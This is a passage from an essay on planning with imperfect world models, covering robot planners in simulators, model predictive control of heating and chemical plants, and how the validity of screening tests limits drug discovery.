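Alrasheed and colleagues studied this situation on 16 Metaworld tasks. Their planner looked five steps ahead, while an expert needed between 16 and 53 steps to finish a task. With the simulator as the world model, moving the target from five steps away to twenty caused the drop from 92% to 41% mentioned earlier. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better prediction could hardly have improved the result.

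The encoding wasn't the cause either, because the runs with the simulator scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. A shorter distance doesn't always mean better progress. To pick something up, a hand may first have to move away from where it will end up, and if the plan ends before the grip, the score reflects only the increased distance. The heater controller that planned three hours ahead had the same problem and started heating too late.

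Making the predicting network 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance at which the planner could tell good actions from random ones. These changes did help:

| Planner with the learned model, replanning after every step | Success |
|---|---|
| Five steps ahead, final goal as the target | 30% |
| Thirty steps ahead, same amount of computation | 47% |
| Thirty steps ahead, six times the computation | 52% |
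| Five steps ahead, intermediate targets five steps away | 76% |

The intermediate targets came from an expert's solution of the same episode, and whoever supplies such targets has already done much of the planning. Assran and colleagues did this when they gave their real robot arm pictures of the grip and the approach. Prediction still mattered, because in an earlier comparison a planner with the expert's intermediate targets but an untrained model succeeded less than 1% of the time.

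### Better prediction without better control

The swap tests are consistent with an older result. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 world models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. They measured how well each model predicted the next step and how well a planner did with it. When they measured accuracy on recordings of expert behaviour, the planner tended to do better with more accurate models. When they measured it on data that covered the whole range of situations, there was no clear relationship.

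They then changed only the last layer of one good cart model, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that made the planner worse without making the predictions worse. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data rose slightly. Lambert and colleagues call this problem objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict everything it sees, but the planner only needs accurate predictions about what affects its choice of action.

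They suggest giving more weight to errors near the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path, which is what the planner is supposed to find. Three years later, Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed the attempted solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and still considered the best way to train such a model an unresolved question.

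In planners that work from images, too, more accurate prediction doesn't always lead to better planning. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. More accurate versions did better when the goal was 25 steps away, but at 100 steps the least accurate one did best. *ATM* (2026) compares models that predict about equally well but differ in planning success. On three tasks, success depended much more on whether the change from one encoding to the next revealed which action had caused it than on prediction accuracy. A model can predict a mostly still scene very accurately but blur the small differences between movements.

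*Not All Errors Matter* separates the two kinds of error in a small artificial world, where an agent on an 8 by 8 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six don't, such as a colour and the position of a wandering object. The two models mentioned earlier have almost equal total errors. With the model whose errors were only in the numbers that don't matter, the planner reached the goal 97% of the time. With the model that also had errors in the numbers that matter, it succeeded 37% of the time.

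Across 55 models, the correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, but −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers, which the paper calls decision-relevant prediction error. Small errors did not hurt planning, even in the relevant numbers, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest square.

Judging a plan is hard because the numbers that matter depend on the task. In another task in the same world, the colour decides which of two goals is safe, and a model that was harmless before becomes dangerous. The researchers knew which numbers mattered because they had built the world. When they tried to work this out from a learned model instead, they got a negative result. A model's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it predicts rare events that decide the outcome, because they hardly affect the average.

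### Can the same model judge plans it didn't find?

In most of DINO-WM's failures on PushT, its score rated the known plan above the one the planner chose, so the planner would have picked the known plan if it had been among the candidates. Jia and colleagues tried something close to this. They added 100 stretches of recorded movements from similar situations to the final candidates, leaving out the recording that the task came from, and used the unchanged score to choose. DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 78 of 96 and JEPA-WM's from 68 to 82, with no earlier success lost. All 30 newly solved tasks had been search failures. As Christiano would expect, the models could be used to identify good plans that the search had missed.

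On Metaworld, adding recorded movements to the options made almost no difference. Planning with DINO-WM selected a recorded movement in one of 112 tasks, and planning with JEPA-WM never did. Jia and colleagues also tested DINO-WM on recorded movements alone, with 30 to choose from in each of 168 new tasks. At least one of the 30 worked in 95% of the tasks. Choosing by score found a working one in 80% of tasks when the score used real outcomes, but in only 50% when it used the model's predictions. A random pick worked in 45%, so a judge using this model would have done barely better than chance. Averaging the 30 movements, without any model, solved 127 of the 168 tasks, though finding the right recordings required knowing the hand's final position.

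How well a model judges plans also depends on where the plans come from. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this using a camera-based world model of a four-legged robot in a maze. Their usual search follows the slope of the score for up to 90 rounds. The plans improved during the first ten rounds. After that, the predicted distance to the target kept shrinking while the real distance stayed about the same, and by the end the gap between the two had nearly doubled.

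They then took 300 moments from the robot's runs and had the same model rank eight plans from each of three sources. They could carry out every plan from the same starting point, which let them compare the model's ranking with the ranking by real results. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. A random pick would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

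| Source of the eight plans | Correlation of the rankings | Model found the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Search with this model | −0.03 | 12% |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27% |
| A network trained to propose plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% |

The model had some ability to judge, but it lost all of that ability on plans the search had optimised against it. Part of the drop may have a less worrying cause, since eight plans from the same search are probably more alike and harder to rank. But the model's average overestimate was also about ten times as large for these plans as for recorded movements, which similarity alone wouldn't explain.

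Liu and colleagues used this result to build a better planner, in which the trained network proposes 100 plans and the world model only chooses among them. The chosen plans ended closer to the target than those from the original search at any length. Alrasheed and colleagues did something similar with an existing robot controller that turns a picture and an instruction directly into movements. The controller proposed eight movements at a time, and the world model chose one, again using the expert's intermediate targets. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, the world model achieved 82% of the gain that a perfect simulator would have brought. Success stayed near zero with unfamiliar objects or movements, because the controller rarely proposed a good movement.

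For pushing a block or crossing a room, the models already predict well enough, and planners mostly fail because their search, guided by a crude measure of distance to the goal, doesn't find the good plans. A judge who sees a finished plan avoids most of that difficulty. When the goal lies beyond the planning horizon, the distance measure misleads the planner even with perfect predictions, but a judge may be better off here too, because the judge can follow a complete plan to its end. On Metaworld's doors and taps, prediction is the hard part, and a judge using the same model has the same problem. A judge is in the worst position when the planner has searched for plans that look better under that model than they are.

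All of these swap tests ran in simulators. Prediction is probably a larger part of the difficulty on real arms. Terver and colleagues found that larger encoders and predictors didn't improve planning in simulated environments but consistently improved it on recordings of a real arm, where objects and lighting vary more and movements are harder to predict.

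## Heating buildings and running chemical plants

V-JEPA 2's planner took 16 seconds to choose one movement of a robot arm. A model predictive controller in a refinery typically chooses new settings for a dozen or more valves and pumps every minute or so, and the search takes only a small part of that time. Engineers get this speed by picking a world model and a score that keep the search easy. Most of their effort goes into obtaining the model.

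### One room with a quadratic cost

Take the house with the exact heat-loss rate of 20% again, but let the heater run at any power $u_t$ between 0 and 1. The planner looks for the six powers that minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{5} u_t^2 + (20 - T_6)^2$$

The same heat-loss equation as before predicts $T_6$, the temperature when the owner comes home. The model is linear, since the final temperature is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each hour's heating. The cost is quadratic, so a large shortfall counts much more than a small one. The best plan runs the heater at 39%, 49%, 61%, 77%, 96% and 100% of full power in successive hours. The house reaches 19.8 °C at a cost of 3.34. Running the heater at full power for just the last four hours would cost 4.

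The problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck on a mediocre plan. If two plans stay within the limits, their average does too, and because the cost function curves upwards, that average plan costs no more than the average of their costs. So if a better plan exists, even a small step towards it lowers the cost, and a search that keeps improving the plan ends up at the best one.

A judge can confirm that the plan is the best one without repeating the search. In every hour when the heater runs below full power, the best power equals the final shortfall times the degrees that an hour of heating at that point would add by the end. The shortfall is 0.24 degrees, and an hour of heating in the fifth hour adds 4 degrees, which gives 0.96, the planned power. For the last hour the product is 1.2, so more heating would still improve the plan, but the heater is already at its limit. The check takes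 six multiplications, whereas confirming that a logistics plan is the shortest may take a new search.

Real controllers have more terms but the same structure. *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control* (Kuntz, Downs and colleagues, 2023) gives the version used on a reactor at Eastman Chemical in Tennessee. Its score adds up the squared distance of each measurement and input from its target and the squared size of every change in an input. Inputs and measurements also have upper and lower limits.

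The argument above fails for on/off heaters, because the average of two on/off plans can run the heater at half power. It also fails for heat pumps that can't run below a minimum power. *What price to pay?* (2025) found that solving the problem with this minimum was impractical on ordinary hardware. It instead solves the problem without the minimum and switches the pump off whenever the answer falls below it.

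Radiators are also hard to plan for, because the heat they give off depends on the water flow multiplied by the drop in water temperature, and planning both at once is not a convex problem. Rockett and Hathway (2017), in *Model-predictive control for non-domestic buildings*, explain that researchers usually plan the heat itself and convert it into flow and temperature afterwards. They complain that the conversion gets little attention, and that a planner that counts only heat can't distinguish efficient from wasteful ways of running a boiler. The search is easy partly because the model leaves out flow and temperature.

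### Getting the model from the plant

To build a model of a chemical plant, engineers traditionally run a step test. They move one input, such as a steam valve, hold it there until the plant settles, and record how every measurement responds. Then they do the same with the next input. A common model of each response has three numbers:

$$y(t) = K\left(1 - e^{-(t-\theta)/\tau}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \theta$$

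Here $K$ is the size of the eventual change, $\theta$ is the delay before the response starts, and $\tau$ is the time the response then takes to complete about 63% of that change. For example, opening a valve by 1% might eventually raise a temperature by 2 degrees, starting after 5 minutes and reaching 63% of that rise 20 minutes later.

A large unit has many such responses. Tai-Ji Control, which sells software for these tests, describes a crude oil tower with 19 inputs and 36 controlled measurements, which makes 684 possible pairs. It reports that moving one input at a time took 14 days and gave a poor model. Two tests with its own product, each lasting two days, moved nine inputs together and then seven, and gave a model good enough for the controller to be running within two weeks.

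The tests also disturb production. Kuntz and colleagues say that most of the cost of installing MPC comes at this stage, because product quality is hard to maintain while engineers push the plant away from its best settings. They avoid much of this disruption by leaving the existing controller on and changing only its targets.

The plant changes after the model is built. Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007) describes a controller at a North Dakota refinery that went into service in 2001 and ran for about a year before changes to the distillation section hurt its performance. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a Japanese survey in which 33% of MPC users called dealing with declining performance a major problem. The people who refit the model are often not the experts who built it. *Project Aims to Bolster Model-Based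 Control* (de Leeuw, 2014) reports that even large refineries don't maintain their controllers adequately, because experts are scarce and expensive.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Papers on heating control often state that modeling takes up to 70% of the effort of setting up model predictive control. For example, *Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation and Model Predictive Control for Buildings* (Mostafavi, Doddi and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey by Ercan Atam and Lieve Helsen for the number.

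The number is older than that survey. In June 2011, about 80 researchers met in Montreal for the first workshop on MPC in buildings. Gregor Henze's editorial *Model predictive control for buildings* (2013) reports that attendees estimated during the closing discussion, without having measured it, that creating and calibrating the model took 70% of project costs. Rockett and Hathway (2017) traced the figure back to this discussion and noted that people in process control widely quote 75%. *Practical Factors of Envelope Model Setup* (Blum, Arendt and colleagues, 2019) then cited Rockett and Hathway for the statement that "studies indicate" 70 to 75%.

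For chemical plants, *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification* (Jørgensen and Lee, 2002) puts modeling at as much as 80 to 90% of the cost and time of designing a control system, without giving a source. So the experts agree that modeling takes most of the work, but the percentages are guesses.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that its team's first MPC installation in a home took about 190 student-days. About 150 of those went into tasks that the team didn't have to repeat when it later tried a different controller on the same infrastructure. If all 150 went into infrastructure, modeling took at most about a fifth of the time.

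*Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) summarises a 2023 workshop on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in commercial buildings. Several speakers said that getting access to data and winning over building operators took far more effort than the algorithms. One company typically pays about $60,000 for permission to change the settings in a large building.

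Researchers are trying to reduce the work that modeling takes anyway. *Semi-automated Thermal Envelope Model Setup for Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Wan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) calculates starting values for a room's heat loss and heat storage from its digital plans. The controller refits the model only when its predictions drift too far from the measurements. Raisch and colleagues pretrained a network to estimate such values for new buildings. In eight simulated buildings, MPC with these estimates cost 13% less than MPC with values from a standard fitting method, and 33% less than a conventional controller. *Very Exciting* (2026) uses a pretrained model in new buildings without any fitting.

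### How much does a better model help?

Blum and colleagues ran something close to a swap test. They simulated a one-room building in which electricity cost five times as much from two to six in the afternoon, and gave the same kind of MPC controller 108 different fitted models. A good controller cools the building in the morning so that its concrete can carry it through the expensive hours. These are three of the results for one week in the heavy concrete building:

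| Model of the building | Energy cost compared with a conventional controller |
|---|---|
| Three heat stores, good starting values, one day of data | about 9% lower |
| One heat store, good starting values, one day of data | about 5% higher |
| Four heat stores, poor starting values, seven days of data | about 10% higher |

The model with one heat store lumps the air and walls together, so it overestimates how long the room will stay cool. With the third model, the search often found no plan that satisfied the limits, probably because the fitted values made no physical sense. So even when the problem is convex, a bad model can look like a search failure.

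Small prediction errors were necessary for good control but didn't guarantee it. In a more extreme case, Raisch and colleagues found that a neural network that predicted temperatures very well cost about 31 times as much in use as their best model, because it predicted poorly in conditions unlike its training data. As with the robot planners, the search can lead the controller into those conditions.

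Kuntz and colleagues replaced the hand-tuned model of a reactor at a real Eastman plant and cut the average cost per step by 38%. The new model came with a better method for estimating the reactor's current state, so better prediction doesn't explain all of the improvement.

A poor model can also be good enough. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, gives an example that works like a leaking tank with a model that leaves out the leak. A pump adds water in proportion to the gap between the target and the level. The modeled tank always settles at the target. The real tank settles at 99% of the target if the pump reacts a hundred times as strongly as the leak, so the missing leak hardly matters, but at 50% if the two are equally strong.

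Industrial controllers also correct for steady errors. They attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to an unknown disturbance and assume the disturbance will continue. With the wrong heat-loss rate of 10%, the controller calculates that 40% power will hold the house at 20 °C, but that much power would hold it at only 10 °C. Once the controller has learned that the house loses 2 degrees an hour more than predicted, it arrives at 80%, which is correct. Kuntz and colleagues restate a theorem that guarantees this correction for a stable controller that isn't up against its limits, provided that the model and its disturbance terms meet certain conditions. The correction helps more with holding a temperature steady than with deciding hours ahead when to start cooling.

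The savings also depend on what the new controller replaces. Henze and colleagues cite a review of 56 field tests that puts typical savings at 15 to 25% compared with conventional rules, and they write that these savings depend as much on the quality of the old controller as on the new one. At their workshop, Filip Jorissen, whose company sells MPC, and David Blum, who led the simulation study above, both said that the old controller matters more. Some existing controllers are very bad. For example, Rockett and Hathway mention a new, award-winning office building that was heating and cooling at the same time.

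Blum's team also tested MPC on two floors of an office building in Berkeley, where it cut the energy use of the rooftop units by about 40% over 31 days of mostly mild weather. Engineers at the site then used the planner to find simple rules for setting the air temperature according to the weather. These achieved much of the saving, so the building no longer needed most of the planning. The rules are also much easier for a building manager to check.

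### Robots in an exact simulator

Planning for a simulated robot needs no fitted model. The search is no longer convex, because feet and fingers make and break contact, but it can still be simple. In 2022, Taylor Howell and colleagues at DeepMind described predictive sampling, a method they had designed mainly as a teaching example. It adds random noise to the current plan to make a batch of variations, runs them all in the simulator, and keeps the plan that scores best, which may be the old one. It then repeats the process from that plan while the robot moves.

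This was surprisingly competitive with established methods that calculate how each action affects the score. The planner replans many times a second, so each search only has to slightly improve a plan that is already fairly good. An exact simulator also can't make a bad plan look better than it is. The remaining difficulty is the score, which people write by hand for each task, balancing terms such as the height of the robot's head and the effort of its motors.

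A real robot's sensors don't measure its position exactly, and its friction and contacts differ from the simulated ones. In 2024, Albert Li, Preston Culbertson and colleagues controlled a real robot hand turning a cube by random sampling in a simulator, using cameras to estimate the cube's position. Their method did about as well as earlier controllers trained in simulation beforehand. In 2025, John Zhang, Howell and colleagues made real four-legged and humanoid robots walk by planning in the same simulator, with a more traditional search and few adjustments for the real world. Frequent replanning seems to correct much of the simulator's error in walking.

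### What a judge of a controller checks

An engineer who has to approve an MPC controller usually starts by checking the model's predictions on data that wasn't used to fit it. Blum's results show why this isn't enough. The engineer should also check how the model responds to each input, which is easier with the three-number models. Forbes and colleagues explain that someone who isn't a control expert can judge whether a delay or an eventual change is plausible, and engineers often accept a slightly less accurate model for this reason. Someone who knows that opening a steam valve can't cool the reactor can reject a model that predicts it will, even if they couldn't build a better one.

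Limits are easier to check than predictions. The optimizer can always keep valves within their range, but it can't guarantee that a temperature will stay within its limits. Kuntz and colleagues therefore let the controller exceed limits on measurements at a penalty. The judge has to check whether that penalty is high enough, and should also check what the controller does when the search finds no acceptable plan.

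In the Berkeley test, a separate watchdog program screened every setting before it reached the equipment. Another company at the workshop plans the temperatures of large buildings once a day, and a building operator reviews the settings before they take effect. Neither check requires predicting the building's temperature as accurately as the planner does.

The judge can test for model error by running the controller against a simulated plant that differs from the controller's model. Suppose the planner for the house assumes a 20% loss rate but the house really loses 25%. If the controller replans every hour without the disturbance correction, the owner comes home to 17.7 °C instead of the 19.4 °C it would have been with the right rate. By the time the problem shows up in the measurements, the heater is running at full power and can't catch up. For this test, the judge needs only a range that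 probably contains the true rate.

People judging a controller can also reject good decisions. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine on which two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. When one pressure reaches its limit, MPC lets the moisture at the first point fall below its target to bring the second closer to its target. Many operators take this for a mistake, and an operator who doesn't understand a controller may switch it off for the rest of the shift. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted path and the limits that force the compromise.

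Henze's editorial describes a large building in Chicago whose operators had always run all three chillers on hot August weekday afternoons. An MPC system found a way to cool it with two, which astonished the operators. They hadn't thought of the plan and couldn't have calculated it, but they could watch the building stay cool with the third chiller off. Afterwards they asked to use the model to test other changes, including new chillers.

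## Choosing drug candidates

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, whereas the operators in Chicago could see in one afternoon that two chillers were enough. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of the drug industry, told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that around 90% of projects fail in people, although presumably almost all of them had worked in mice and cells.

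Chemists usually start from a target, a protein that seems to drive a disease. They run large collections of molecules through an assay, a laboratory test that scores each molecule, for example on how strongly it binds to the target. They improve the best molecules, try them in animals and send a few into trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual pass rates for the three phases as about 70%, 33% and 25 to 30%, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three.

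In planning terms, each molecule is a candidate plan and screening is the search. The assays and animals are the world model, because they stand in for a patient.

### A bigger search and fewer drugs

Searching for drug candidates has become much faster and cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a collection of molecules against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s, and reading DNA, which helps to find new targets, is over a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Scannell named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, which describes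 the steady improvement of computer chips.

Antibiotics show how a small search can beat a huge one. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes at most and found one that protected infected mice. It led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. The dye had no effect on bacteria in a dish because the body has to convert it into its active form, so a screen in dishes alone would have missed it.

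Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, contrast Domagk's tests in mice with GlaxoSmithKline's 67 screening campaigns in the years around 2000. Each campaign tested up to 500,000 molecules against a protein that bacteria need. The campaigns produced five leads and no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people, and 34 companies that ran such screens did no better. Many of the molecules that hit the isolated protein probably couldn't get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumped them out again. Domagk's tests had checked for both problems automatically because they used live, infected animals.

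The comparison isn't a clean swap test, because the later companies wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their collections held few suitable molecules. But the industry had found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with tests like Domagk's.

### How Scannell and Bosley's model works

The model treats drug discovery as a choice among candidates with an imperfect score. Each candidate has a test score, $Y$, and a value for how well it would work in people, $R$, which nobody knows yet. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, $\rho$, is the test's predictive validity, or how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking by real effect.

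The company takes forward every candidate whose score reaches a threshold $y_t$. At a threshold of 2.32 only the top hundredth pass, so the company must test about 100 candidates for each one it selects. At 3.09 it must test about 1,000. Raising the threshold therefore means searching more. A second threshold, $r_t$, marks how well a drug must work in people to succeed. The share of selected candidates that succeed is

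$$\frac{P(Y \ge y_t \text{ and } R \ge r_t)}{P(Y \ge y_t)}$$

Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is good enough and the company selects the top one in 10,000. The selected candidates have an average score of 3.96. If the correlation is 0.4, their average effect in people is 0.4 × 3.96 = 1.58, about half of the 3.09 they need. Individual candidates vary around that average, and about 5% are good enough. With a correlation of 0.5, the average rises to 1.98 and about 10% are good enough. Scannell and colleagues calculate that a company could also get from 5% to 10% by keeping the test with a correlation of 0.4 and screening about 40 times as many molecules.

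Scannell and Bosley varied the correlation, the number of molecules screened and the rarity of good candidates. Over much of the range they tested, a change of 0.1 in the correlation, which most scientists would regard as noise, mattered more than a tenfold change in the number screened. In places it could offset a hundredfold change. When the correlation was very low, screening thousands of times more molecules achieved almost nothing, so it makes sense to improve the test before scaling it up.

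Scannell and colleagues apply the model to the antibiotics, guessing a correlation of 0.8 for a test like Domagk's and 0.2 for the later screens. With these values, the best of 200 molecules in a test like Domagk's has about a 9% chance of working in people, compared with about 2% for the best of ten million in the later screens.

### An illustration with one winner

The trade between accuracy and numbers is easier to see in a simpler version, which is only an illustration and leaves out the thresholds. A company tests $N$ candidates and develops the one with the top score. Its expected quality is

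$$\rho \times m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. Quality here is the effect in people, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Correlation between test and effect in people | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
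| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 |

With a correlation of 0.5, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising the correlation to 0.6 and screening only 1,000 gives 1.94. The company would have to screen about 12,000 candidates to match that with the old test. The advantage of improving the test over screening more candidates is far larger when the test is poor. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 increases expected quality as much as screening about 13 billion candidates instead of 1,000.

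This is because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws, as with the optimizer's curse, while the correlation multiplies the entire expected maximum.

### Several tests in a row

A real candidate has to pass a series of tests. Scannell and Bosley compare such series in a case where a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes its top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Two tests at 0.7 need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70. The single test also selects a higher share of good candidates.

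A second test helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. If it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with the effect in people, adding it can lower the share of selected candidates that succeed. Agreement between two animal tests is therefore weak evidence that either one predicts the effect in people.

By 2007, stroke researchers had found some evidence of benefit in animals for at least 883 candidate treatments and had tried 97 of them in people. Only aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug clearly worked. Timing was part of the trouble. In 19 animal studies of the drug tirilazad, the typical delay between the stroke and the first dose was 10 minutes, compared with five hours in the failed human trials.

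Nobody needed to understand the chemistry of tirilazad to notice that gap. Scannell and colleagues suggest that people who approve drug projects should judge the test as well as the candidate, by asking how closely the animal's disease, the dosing and the measurements match what happens in patients. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set up the criteria and another week or two for each rodent test. Judging a test this way is much less work than predicting whether a particular drug will work. But the expert has to be willing to say that the test is bad, and Scannell told Lubroth that people seldom call their own tests rubbish, because they fear that their projects will lose funding.

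A test can also work better for some diseases than for others. For decades, cancer researchers screened drugs on fast-growing cells. The drugs they found cured some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with slow-growing tumours. MuZero's learned model was similarly limited, predicting best near the strategies it had learned from.

Hepatitis C is the clearest case of a better test leading to better drugs. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but couldn't grow it reliably in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs. In 1999 Volker Lohmann and colleagues reported replicons, cut-down copies of the virus's genetic material that multiply in cultured cells. Companies used replicons to discover most of the first drugs that attack the virus directly, and to refine all of those drugs. The earlier treatment was hard to tolerate and often failed,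 while the new drugs cure most patients quickly. Improvements in chemistry also contributed, but without replicons the companies could hardly have started.

### Did worse tests cause the decline?

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average validity of the tests in use fell over the decades, cancelling out the gains in speed. Good tests lead to effective drugs and are then needed less. For example, tests of stomach acid led to such effective ulcer drugs that there was little reason to look for more. Poor tests stay in use because the diseases they are used to study remain uncured.

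The model can't prove this hypothesis, because it shows how much damage a small fall in validity could do, not that a fall occurred. The bell curves are a simplification, although the two researchers tried other distributions and usually got similar results. The conclusions apply mainly to the early stages, where fewer than about one candidate in ten is good enough. Scannell has a good argument, but he also has an interest in the answer, because he has sold consulting services to companies that make better tests.

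Measuring a test's validity directly is almost impossible, because a company would have to give people a representative sample of molecules, including the ones the test rejected. The drugs that reach people are the top scorers, and the correlation between score and outcome is much weaker among them. If a test has a correlation of 0.5 across all candidates, the correlation among its top 1% is only about 0.18. Even with a representative sample, researchers would need hundreds of drugs to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence.

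In 2012 Scannell proposed four causes for the decline, and still thinks they are broadly right for the years up to 2010. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones. Regulators have become more cautious, partly because society wanted them to. Companies got used to solving problems by spending money. Companies also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds of success. Only this last cause is about validity. Since 2010 the number of new drugs per billion dollars has stayed roughly flat, and nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed.

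Even if poor tests are the main problem, a company may have little reason to improve them. It can patent a molecule, but once it publishes early trial results, competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the better test.

### Protein binders, where a filter worked

Better prediction quickly helped one part of the field, the design of binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target and can be starting points for drugs. Until a few years ago, designers often had to make many thousands of proteins for each target, because usually fewer than one in a hundred worked. Some didn't fold into the intended shape, and others folded correctly but didn't bind.

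In 2023 Nathaniel Bennett, Brian Coventry and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington began filtering designs with AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, or a similar program, RoseTTAFold. They kept the designs that were predicted to fold and fit the target as planned. This raised the success rate in laboratory tests nearly tenfold. The same year, Joseph Watson and colleagues in Baker's laboratory combined this filter with a better way of generating designs. They made 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound.

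In 2025 Martin Pacesa, Lennart Nickel and colleagues published BindCraft, which searches directly for proteins that AlphaFold2 rates as good binders. Success rates ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target. Such a search could easily find proteins that score well only because of AlphaFold2's errors, so they checked the results with a version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins, not on pairs.

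The filter worked because it predicts something close to what the laboratory measures, and laboratory results arrive within weeks. In *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz, a drug industry veteran, writes that AI does well when there are enough relevant data, a clear objective and quick, reliable feedback. Predicting protein structure meets all three conditions, with decades of measured structures to learn from, but predicting a drug's effect on a patient usually meets none.

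Binding is also only the first requirement. A drug has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, do little harm elsewhere and change the course of the disease. Databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. A filter that finds binders ten times as often saves much laboratory work, but the company still doesn't know whether blocking the target will help anyone.

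### AI-designed drugs in trials

By October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In June 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported that zasocitinib had also beaten Sotyktu, an existing pill. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

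People dispute how much credit AI deserves for this success. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, used physical simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 molecules, but its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Zasocitinib also blocks the same protein as the pill it beat. Earlier trials had already shown that blocking this protein helps people with psoriasis, so simulation and machine learning were needed only to find a better molecule.

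Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's candidate drug for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a harder test because AI proposed both the molecule and its target. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked the target, a protein, to fibrosis before. In a phase 2a trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the top dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups. A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029.

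Other candidates have done worse. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got past an early trial. Fortune (2025) describes a mid-stage trial of a drug from Recursion, another AI company, for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. The drug was safe, but there was little evidence that it worked.

Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last in later phases. We would expect this if AI mainly produces better molecules. Phase 1 mostly tests safety and dose, which depend heavily on the molecule, while phase 2 is the first serious test of whether the target matters in patients. There are still too few drugs to be sure.

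In a 2026 review, Shaywitz and a group led by Andreas Bender called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". They calculated that improving success in the clinic, especially around phase 2, would raise productivity more than equal improvements in speed or cost. Szalay, writing for the OECD, agrees that reducing failures is generally the best option but makes an exception for the earliest stages, where running fewer experiments saves more. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, thinks the missing piece is knowledge of human biology. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, which suggests that companies concentrate on the few targets for which they trust the prediction.

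### How a regulator decides

The FDA has to judge drugs made by companies that know far more about them than it does. It handles this mostly by requiring trials, so it doesn't have to predict a drug's effect from its chemistry. It even approves some drugs when nobody knows how they work. Scientists have changed their explanation of how lithium treats bipolar disorder, but the drug works just as well as before.

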